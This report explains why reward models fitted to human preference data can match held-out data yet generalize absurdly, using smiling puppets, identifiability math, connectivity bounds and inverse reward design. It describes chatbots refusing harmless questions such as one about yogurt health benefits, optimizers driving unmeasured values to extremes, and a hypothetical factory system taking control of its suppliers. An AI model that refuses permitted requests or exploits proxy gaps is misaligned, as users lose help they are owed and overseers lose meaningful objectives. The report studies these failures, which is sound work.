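# Why models of human preferences make errors that fit the data and look absurd to people

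## What these errors are and how they arise

A model of human preferences is a program that predicts which of two things people would choose. Developers build one by collecting choices or ratings from a group of people and fitting a statistical model to that data. They then use its predictions in place of those people's judgments, most often to train a chatbot, which takes far more judgments than it is practical to collect by hand. Some of these models predict choices well on every ordinary test but, in an unfamiliar case, make a prediction that the same people find ridiculous.

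*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a simple case in which a learner is trained on real examples of happy people, rated high, and of pointless human suffering, rated low. The simplest rule that fits these examples is that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are very valuable. Under that rule, a hall full of mechanical puppets that smile and say they are happy scores as well as a hall full of happy people. It may well score better, since puppets are cheap and more of them can fit in the hall.

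In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a system to recognize positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building a more intelligent system to bring about as many of them as possible. Soares pointed out that cheap puppets would satisfy that goal best, and Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. The people who supplied the ratings would quickly reject the puppets, but even someone who works on the problem can easily fail to consider them.

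### The definition

Two conditions define the error. First, the learner's rule fits the data, including examples held out of training, and is favored by the learner's prior, which is how plausible the learner treats each rule as being before it sees the data. Second, the people being modeled immediately reject the rule's result in some new case, without needing more evidence.

Machine-learning researchers use the word misgeneralization for any rule that fits the training data but gives unwanted answers on new cases. This report covers a narrower group, the errors that still look absurd to people after some thought. A surprising answer can be right, for example when a model applies people's own principle more consistently than they do, and people may come to agree with it on reflection.

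### The parts of a preference model

Developers train a reward model on preference data, which records which of two outcomes or responses a person preferred. A typical record contains a Reddit post, two summaries of it, and a rater's choice of the second. After training on many such records, the model gives each response a score, such as 0.5 for the first summary and 2.0 for the second. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general way of using reward models to get machines to do what their users want. People's feedback trains the reward model, and a second system learns by trial and error to earn high scores from it. The paper states its assumption that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough.

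To turn scores into predicted choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it treats each item as having a hidden strength and each observed choice as a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's score, r(A), minus B's score, r(B):

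$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the second summary scores 2.0 and the first scores 0.5, the model predicts about an 82% chance that a rater picks the second. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Developers then check held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but not used in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained three-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The models picked the summary people had preferred in about 71% of unseen pairs.

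A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the cases the training data came from. The puppets are one example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes a more common one, in which raters compare answers from one chatbot. A chatbot trained to earn high scores then starts to write different kinds of answers, which nobody has compared.

A learner's prior might make "smiling faces are good" more plausible from the start than "felt happiness is good", because a camera records the smile and not the feeling. Most neural networks contain no explicit list of rules and their plausibilities, so their inductive bias, a tendency to pick some rules over others that fit the data equally well, acts as their prior. For example, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, expected an image classifier to find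 very simple boundaries such as overall brightness. Developers can partly predict how human and machine priors differ, but the definition requires only that they differ.

### How a wrong rule passes every test

Suppose the happiness data contain only scenes with real people in them, and everyone who looks happy is happy. One rule adds a point for each being that feels happy. Another adds a point for each human-shaped thing that looks happy. Each scene in the data gets the same score under both rules, so the Bradley–Terry formula yields the same probabilities. The rules are therefore equally accurate on these data, and only the prior can favor one over the other.

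Now compare ten happy people with a thousand smiling puppets. The first rule favors the people by 10 points to 0, the second favors the puppets by 1,000 to 10. Put a gap of 990 points into the formula and the predicted chance that a person prefers the puppets is, for any practical purpose, 100%. So the model's stated confidence gives no warning. (The algebra of which features a data set leaves undecided is a subject of its own.)

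D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this situation is common. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. In models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they changed only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Held-out performance stayed the same, but behavior on tests of specific requirements varied from model to model.

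Eisenstein and colleagues found the same in reward models. They pretrained five language models (the base models) that differed only in random seed, then built five reward models from each. Among reward models of the same size, held-out accuracy on the summaries and on a set of chatbot dialogues varied by less than one percentage point. But when two reward models with different base models each chose the best of sixteen candidate answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Many of those disagreements may have been between answers of similar quality, so the experiment does not show that any choice was absurd. It does show that reward models can learn different rules from the same preference data and be about equally accurate, and that an arbitrary choice of seed can determine which rule a developer gets. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that when a chatbot's reward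 is underspecified, the behaviors that end up rewarded depend on the training data and the chatbot's inductive biases.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an absurd error by a working reward model. Chatbots were trained to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and when harmlessness carried most of the weight, they refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while a second reward model, not used in the training, gave them negative ones. The first model probably made this error because raters had mostly compared answers to dangerous requests, though this is a conjecture. In those comparisons, the rules "refusing is good" and "refusing dangerous requests is good" favor the same answer nearly every time.

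### Why the obvious is missing from the data

The puppet rule survives because no training example contradicts it. A single puppet with a low rating would count heavily against it. Soares thought it entirely plausible that someone assembling such a data set would leave the puppets out, and asked how many other insights go unrecorded because they seem "too obvious". The same person usually assembles the test set, so a dimension of value missing from the training data is likely to be missing from the test data too, which makes held-out accuracy poor protection against these errors.

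Linguists call the general habit of leaving out what listeners already know reporting bias. Because of it, "people murder" appears more often in written text than "people breathe". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, measured the effect in image captions. Someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, would not normally mention that it contains no parrots. They estimated that real uses of negation made up about 0.1% of one web collection of captions, and real uses of spatial terms such as "left of" about the same. Openly available models trained on captions of this kind scored on average 54 points below humans on questions about space, time, counting and negation. Larger models and more captions did not close the gap, but asking annotators for the missing information helped.

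A caption writer decides what to mention, but a rater only chooses between the two responses on the screen. In preference data, the omission therefore happens earlier, when somebody decides which pairs are worth comparing, and even a careful rater can't supply the missing judgment. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a similar argument from philosophy, that humans care about much more than their actions can demonstrate and a machine must predict the rest from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalization problem.

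Evidence also suggests that larger models sometimes recover what people leave unsaid. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested language models on the typical colors of objects, which writers seldom state. Smaller models were known to exaggerate the unusual colors that texts do mention, but very large ones overcame some of this. A base model may well have learned the obvious fact from its training text, but a reward model built from it won't necessarily give that fact any weight.

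### Overfitting, noisy labels and weak models

Three better-known problems can look like this error but need different fixes. An old story about tanks illustrates the first.

In the story, an army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take a hundred photographs of woods with tanks and a hundred of woods without, train the network on half, and test it on the rest. It classifies every one correctly. The army then tries it on its own photographs, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers' photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

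The tank story almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, finds no original source. It traces the story to a probable origin in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, in the audience at a talk, suggested that a network might be detecting brightness. Taylor and colleagues relate the closest thing to a real instance, an anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory sorted microscope slides of bugs with remarkable accuracy, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because the staff had prepared different bugs on different days.

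The story is still useful as a parable in the version above, where the network passes the test on held-out photographs because it has learned a good rule about the wrong thing. In other versions it fails that test because it has overfit, memorizing its examples and learning nothing that carries over, and held-out accuracy exposes this immediately. The training photographs alone cannot settle which concept was meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* observes that a person shown the same photographs might notice several candidates (tanks, clouds, brightness) and ask which one was intended.

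Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the two faults separately in reward models. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference data sets, so that each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. They measured how much the model memorized a pair by comparing how well it predicted that pair with and without having trained on it. Few pairs depended heavily on memorization. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple signs of a preferred answer, such as its length or whether it complied with the request. The reward model in the yogurt case overvalued refusal rather than compliance, but in both cases the score depended too little on what the user had asked for.

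Noisy labels are records in which a rater misclicked or was not paying attention. They lower held-out accuracy, but if the slips are random, collecting more records of the same kind averages them out. In the happiness example, every label is correct, and a million more like them would change nothing. A consistent slant in the data, by contrast, can make the wrong rule fit better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. In those images, the ink was a better predictor than the skin. Likewise, if hurried raters really do favor longer answers, a reward model that favors length accurately reproduces their choices, and the developers' assumptions about their raters are the first thing to question.

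*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates a real but modest problem, because large and varied data sets remove shortcuts that work only in a few categories. This seems fair for photographs, since a large enough collection will include tanks in sunshine. The argument is weaker when the case that would expose the shortcut is one that nobody thinks to include. For example, a more varied set of ordinary comparisons would still not include puppets.

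Lastly, a model can follow the puppet rule even if it knows full well what puppets are. A model too crude to tell a puppet from a person would also score puppets highly, but a more capable model would fix that error. Soares stressed that a system able to work out what its designers intended will not necessarily act on it. People disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. One reader, commenting on Arbital's page, objected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict how a human would classify the odd cases, so the difficulty is motivation rather than inference. The reply was that a system learning by induction what its user wants cannot assume at each step that the problem is already solved. Both points hold for reward models today. A current language model, asked directly, will say that a smiling puppet is not happy. Whether a reward model built from it uses that knowledge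 in its scores depends on the training, and comparisons without puppets do nothing to connect that knowledge to the scores.

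## Finding what the preference data leave undecided

Before training a model on a set of comparisons, a developer can often work out what the comparisons leave undecided. The calculation is exact when the reward is linear, meaning that an outcome's score is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ. The features φ are a list of numbers that describe the outcome, and w is the list of their weights.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, which is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) for weights w and features φ. The data therefore constrain the weights only along the feature differences between options that people compared. Suppose u·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0 for every compared pair. Then adding u to the weights leaves the probability of every recorded choice unchanged, so no statistical method can use those records to distinguish w from w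 + u.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the mildest case. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all predictions for that prompt unchanged, so a raw score has no absolute meaning. This is harmless because the same answer still ranks first. Changes do harm when they cancel out in the training pairs but not in later ones. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls the directions that comparisons can inform the identifiable subspace, and restricts its analysis to them. Absurd errors like the puppet example come from directions outside this subspace.

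A Bayesian learner multiplies its prior by the likelihood, the probability that each candidate rule gives to the data. The likelihood is flat along an open direction. If the prior treats the fixed and open parts of the weights as independent, the posterior (what the learner believes after seeing the data) therefore equals the prior along that direction. Otherwise, learning about the fixed part can shift beliefs about the open part, but only through a connection already in the prior. A feature that people care about and whose weight stays open in this way is an underdetermined value dimension.

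Each training pair has a feature difference δ. The open directions are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero of the average of δδᵀ over the data set.

### A person, a chair and a doll

Take two features, displayed happiness h and the presence of a mind m. Every training pair sets a cheerful person, at (1,1), against an ordinary object such as a chair, at (0,0), so every difference is (1,1). If people choose the person 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

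$$w_h + w_m = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Weights of (2,0), (1,1), (0,2) and even (5,−3) all fit the data equally well.

Developers commonly settle such ties with ridge regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Among pairs of weights that add up to 2, (1,1) has the smallest sum of squares, 2, compared with 4 for (0,2). But the people who made the choices cared only about the mind, not the smile, which corresponds to (0,2). Ridge regularization is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centered on zero, and in this example that prior alone determines how the total weight is divided.

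Now add a doll with a very wide smile and no mind, at (3,0).

| Outcome | Features (h, m) | Learned score, weights (1,1) | People's score, weights (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cheerful person | (1,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Doll | (3,0) | 3 | 0 |

The learned model predicts that 73% of people would choose the doll over the person, while people's real weights give 12%. On held-out pairs of people and chairs, both sets of weights predict the person every time and are right 88% of the time.

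### Why more data of the same kind changes nothing

It helps to replace the two weights with their sum, s = w_h + w_m, and their difference, d = w_h − w_m. If people choose the person in 88% of n pairs, the log-likelihood is

$$n\left[\,0.88\,\log \sigma(s) + 0.12\,\log(1-\sigma(s))\,\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function. The difference d does not appear in it. Collecting more pairs increases n, which sharpens the estimate of s and multiplies a function that is already flat in d. The table shows the learner's remaining uncertainty, as a standard deviation, starting from an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1 on each weight.

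| Pairs collected | Uncertainty in the sum | Uncertainty in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 1.41 |

The doll's score minus the person's is s/2 + 3d/2. After a million pairs, a learner that kept its whole posterior would estimate this gap as 1, give or take 2.1, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that people score the person higher. An ordinary reward model keeps only the best-fitting weights, so it outputs a gap of 1 with no indication of this uncertainty.

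A different kind of pair, the doll against the person, can determine the weights with few comparisons. If about 88 of a hundred people choose the person, then 2w_h − w_m must be about −2. Together with the first equation, this gives w_h = 0 and w_m = 2.

The recorded percentages can also be ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who pay limited attention and lean by default toward one answer or the other. It proves that for any proposed scores, and any assumed level of attention to each pair, some set of default leanings would produce exactly the observed choices. A larger network, a Bayesian prior or more records of the same kind can't by themselves recover what the raters would have said after deliberating. So even the sum of 2 in the doll example depends on an assumption about how people choose.

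### Margin and connectivity

Real data sets usually contain at least a few pairs that bear on a given direction, and the developer needs to know whether those pairs are enough to settle it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two quantities that determine this.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. When the margin is large, a model can estimate the scores badly and still rank the pair correctly.

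Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in the test pairs. Take two reward functions, f and g, that the model could learn, and write Δf for the difference between the scores f gives to the two responses in a pair. Then connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}}$$

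The infimum is the worst case. If λ is near zero, there are two reward functions that almost agree on the training data but clearly disagree on the test data. For linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix described earlier, after rescaling by the corresponding matrix for the test pairs.

Suppose half the test pairs compare a person with a chair and half compare the doll with a person. Connectivity is 0 if no training pairs include the doll, and rises to 0.02 if 1% of them do.

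Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that combines the two quantities. For the case where the true scores are among those the model can represent, it is

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) - \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

Here D is a constant, and C grows with the model's flexibility and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Lowering the connectivity from 1 to 0.02 makes the second part fifty times larger. Offsetting that increase would take about 2,500 times as many records of the same mixture, according to the bound, which is pessimistic. At a connectivity of 0, the bound gives no guarantee, however large the data set.

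They also measured both quantities on four public preference data sets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP uses votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They took 10,000 pairs from each data set and fitted a linear reward to the internal features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they left unchanged. They then tested all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback pairs, newly labeled by a strong existing reward model.

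| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety data sets have large margins, but they cover the general-purpose test pairs poorly and give the lowest accuracy. SHP has the smallest margins and the highest connectivity, and it gives higher accuracy than either safety set. UltraFeedback does well on both measures and gives the highest accuracy.

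The comparison covers only four data sets, and the fit between connectivity and accuracy is loose. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. Connectivity should be 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback measured against itself has a connectivity of about 0.0009, probably because 10,000 pairs are too few for a model with thousands of internal features. The figures seem better suited to ranking data sets than to judging any one of them alone.

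In a smaller experiment with sixteen artificial items and known true scores, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity is therefore more useful for detecting poor accuracy than for confirming good accuracy.

The connectivity formula uses only the pairs, not anyone's choices between them, so a developer can write down a few hundred unfamiliar pairs and compute whether the existing data bear on them before paying any raters. Low connectivity under the linear version is enough for a warning, because a more flexible class of models that includes the linear ones can only have equal or lower connectivity.

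The weakness is that someone still has to think of the dolls. If neither the training set nor the test set contains one, connectivity is a perfect 1. Soares listed as an open problem how a system could find for itself the dimensions that its data barely constrain. He expected many of them, such as wind patterns or elevation, to interest no one, and thought "does it have a brain?" might come late in a long list. Choosing which dimensions to ask people about is harder than computing them.

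### What an optimizer does with a missing variable

A gap of this kind may do little damage while a model only scores ordinary cases, but it does more when another system searches for whatever scores highest. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

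Soares applied the remark to the smiling puppets. Every possible outcome can be placed along three axes: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region, where these things are about two meters tall and matter morally. A goal defined only by the number leads far outside that region, to the smallest things that can imitate a smile, which have little moral worth.

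Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the remark into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually requires less of another. A robot maximizes a proxy, an objective that includes only some of these attributes. They proved that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little, spend the freed resources on one in the proxy, and get a higher score.

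Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no quantity can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, the designer's total rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two quantities the proxy includes.

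Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster. It depends on how low the minimum is and whether gains elsewhere can make up for the loss. Their second theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy is dangerous. For any level of satisfaction, the set of achievable worlds at least that good must be closed and bounded, so that nobody can keep lowering one attribute forever and stay equally satisfied by gaining others. When this holds, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's satisfaction below any given level.

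The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that the remark still applies even when the target is an ordinary value. Random events disturb a factory's production, so a system told to make the usual number of widgets, and penalized for missing that target, gains by keeping output unusually steady. It could do this by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The argument seems right for a system that plans far ahead and can act on the world at large, but much less relevant to one that only chooses among sixteen candidate answers.

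Unlike these examples, a learned reward model usually gives the neglected feature some weight, which comes from the prior. In the doll example, a mind still adds 1 point to the score when it should add 2. But a search for high scores ends up with wide smiles, because one being can have at most one mind, while a painted smile can always get wider. The search drops the mind as soon as including it lowers the rest of the score by more than the mind adds.

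### Inverse reward design

A system could keep track of which weights the data leave undecided and act carefully where those weights matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for this. It uses a reward function that a designer wrote by hand instead of a set of comparisons, but that function leaves weights undecided in the same way.

In the running example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and the target, and checks that the robot behaves well on maps containing only those three. She never thinks about lava, so when the robot is later on a map with lava, its reward function gives lava some arbitrary value.

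The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function the better the behavior it produces in the training environment, as judged by her true reward. So the written reward is evidence about what she wants on the maps she had in mind, and says nothing about other maps. With a linear reward, Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)\,d\tilde w$$

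Here w̃ is the reward the designer wrote, M̃ is the training environment, and w is a candidate for her true reward. The vector φ̃ holds the average features of the robot's behavior when it follows w̃ in M̃, such as how much time it spends on grass. P(w) is the prior, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term Z̃(w) adds up the same quantity over every reward she could have written, which keeps a candidate from seeming likely merely because it scores everything highly.

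No training map contains lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the formula's numerator and Z̃(w), and its posterior equals its prior, as it should. Computing Z̃(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of rewards. The other treats the robot's training behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times and applies an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

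A posterior helps only if the planner uses its spread. Maximizing the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, and in the doll example the average is (1,1), so the result is the doll again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled weights from the posterior and had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples.

They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. They counted how often the robot touched lava, comparing their method with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four conditions:

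- The robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but nothing in training bears on the lava weight.
- Two sensors agree about terrain in training, and at test time lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- The robot sees only 50 raw numbers for each cell, and the designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains.
- A classifier first sorts each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the category.

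In the first two conditions, the robot with inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava and the misleading cells, while the literal robot often entered them. The third gave much the same result, even though no feature stood for lava. In the fourth, every method did considerably worse. The classifier had to give each lava cell a familiar label, and with several such cells on a map, it had a fair chance of labeling at least one as the target. This labeling also removed much of the evidence that the terrain was unfamiliar, before the reward was even used.

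The worst-case planner also needs a zero point, because rewards are only relative. Shifting the features so that one option scores zero under all weights makes the planner pick that option unless another beats it under every weight in the sample. In these tests, the average features from the training map worked best as the zero point, probably because the test maps still had routes much like the training ones. Taking the worst case separately at each step, rather than once for the whole path, also made the robot more reliable.

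This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that it would also steer around a giant pot of gold. In the doll example, if the difference between the two weights can vary by two standard deviations either way while their sum stays at 2, the cheerful person always scores 2. The doll's worst score is about −1.2, so the planner rightly rejects it. But the planner also rejects two people with blank faces, at (0,2), because their worst score is about −0.8. By people's real weights they score 4, twice as much as the one cheerful person. The equivalent for a chatbot would be rejecting any good answer of a kind that raters had never seen.

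More information about what people want reduces the need for caution, and comparisons between second-rate options can reveal preferences that the best choice doesn't. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. A customer adjusts its reward until it picks the $7 nonstop flight, the best on offer. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Her reward shows that this flight is best but not how she feels about overnight flights, and a person with the same information couldn't guess that either. If she has to choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one, neither of which she would book today, her answer shows whether she would pay the difference to avoid flying overnight.

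In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) got more information by asking people to write a separate reward for each training environment and then combining these with the same kind of formula. In their two main user studies, a grid world and a robot arm, people took about half as long to write separate rewards as to write one reward for all the training environments, and the robot lost on average 70% less reward in new environments. The gain did not come from caution, because the robot planned with the average weights and took no special care over uncertain ones.

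Inverse reward design has limits that more environments would not remove. It assumes the reward is a linear combination of given features, and if no such combination comes close to what the designer wants, no reward in the posterior will either. This would happen if terrain were described only by its red, green and blue values. The method also represents the designer's skill with a single number, β, and treats her mistakes as random. If a designer makes the same mistake on every map, or a rater always prefers the longer answer, that assumption is false, and the formula treats the repeated mistake as evidence of what the person wants.

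## Stating assumptions about human mistakes

More comparisons can show how much people value a doll's smile, but no number of them can show which choices were mistakes. Suppose a woman eats cake every night. She may love cake, or she may regret it each time. A developer can predict that she will eat cake without knowing which is true, but to serve her preferences, the developer has to assume something about how she makes mistakes.

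Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that we cannot derive an assumption about human mistakes from observation. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from behavior. To rule out a shortage of data, they supposed that the learner has complete information about what the person would do in every possible situation.

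### Planners, rewards and cake

A policy, π, gives the person's action in each situation. A reward, R, scores each action in each situation. A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if the planner turns that reward into exactly that policy, or p(R) = π.

At least three pairs are compatible with the cake:

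| What she wants | Score of cake | Score of no cake | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Buy cake |
| To avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Hide the cake |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows habit | Anything |

All three models predict that she eats cake every night. Only the first, or a mild variant in which she likes cake but eats more than she wants to, seems sensible to people. Asking her doesn't show which model is right, because what she says is also part of her policy. If she says she loves cake, that also fits the model in which she hates cake and always acts against her own interests, because saying so will get her more cake.

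Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π is enough to prove this. Behavior alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, even one that gives its highest reward for burning down the kitchen.

They then describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

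- The indifferent planner ignores its reward and outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The greedy pair looks sensible in the cake example only because the woman hasn't made a mistake yet. If she puts salt in the batter instead of sugar, the pair gives that action a 1 as well, which implies that she wanted salt.

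Any pair can also be reversed. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it does with a reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Whatever the true account of the woman is, her behavior fits it no better than it fits an account in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans to get the opposite of what she wants.

A helper that doesn't know the reward can't hedge its way out of this either. Its regret is the reward it loses by not acting in the best way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds that for any policy π the helper follows,

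$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever strategy the helper uses, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1. A helper that serves cake to someone who scores cake at −1 and going without at 1 loses 2 points. Tossing a coin to decide whether to serve it limits the expected loss to 1 however she feels, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

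### Does simplicity help?

When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and this takes one short instruction. So the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair compatible with it.
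2. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines are enough to build any of the degenerate pairs. They are therefore nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn the sane pair into its reverse, so these two are about equally simple.
4. The sane pair has to specify which choices are mistakes, and how bad, and the policy doesn't include this. So the sane pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

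The evidence for the last step comes from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sane pair must specify how much of each price was a mistake, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When given the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, they differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

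A standard simplicity prior halves a program's plausibility for each extra bit of length. If the sane pair were only 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would start out about a million times less plausible, and no observation could change that ratio, since both pairs predict everything the person does.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest when the measure also counts running time, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a pair that describes a woman as acting by habit in half of situations and greedily in the other half.

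### Where the argument is weak

Program length depends on the programming language. The argument fails in a language designed so that the single character "0" stands for the sane pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a function or finding a maximum take little code. Every language in common use seems to qualify, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer no formal test for how short the code for these operations must be.

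One reviewer of the version submitted to NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, pressed this point in the published reviews (NIPS, 2018), arguing that if the constants in the proof are large, "among the simplest" could cover an enormous number of pairs. The reviewer also thought that the claim that sane pairs are complex needed more justification, though the authors' reply persuaded them to raise their score. In the final version, that claim is a conjecture.

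This is the weakest step, because a sane pair can contain more information than the policy and still be part of the shortest program that produces the policy. If people really do want things and plan imperfectly to get them, the shortest description of the woman's behavior may include her wants and her plans. A degenerate pair would then have to include all of that plus a few more lines. The same argument would seem to prove that simplicity can't find the laws of physics, since "everything happens as it did happen" is a law that fits any starting conditions. But a physicist can often accept any law that predicts correctly, including what would happen in experiments nobody runs, while a helper needs to know which part of the woman's behavior reflects what she wants.

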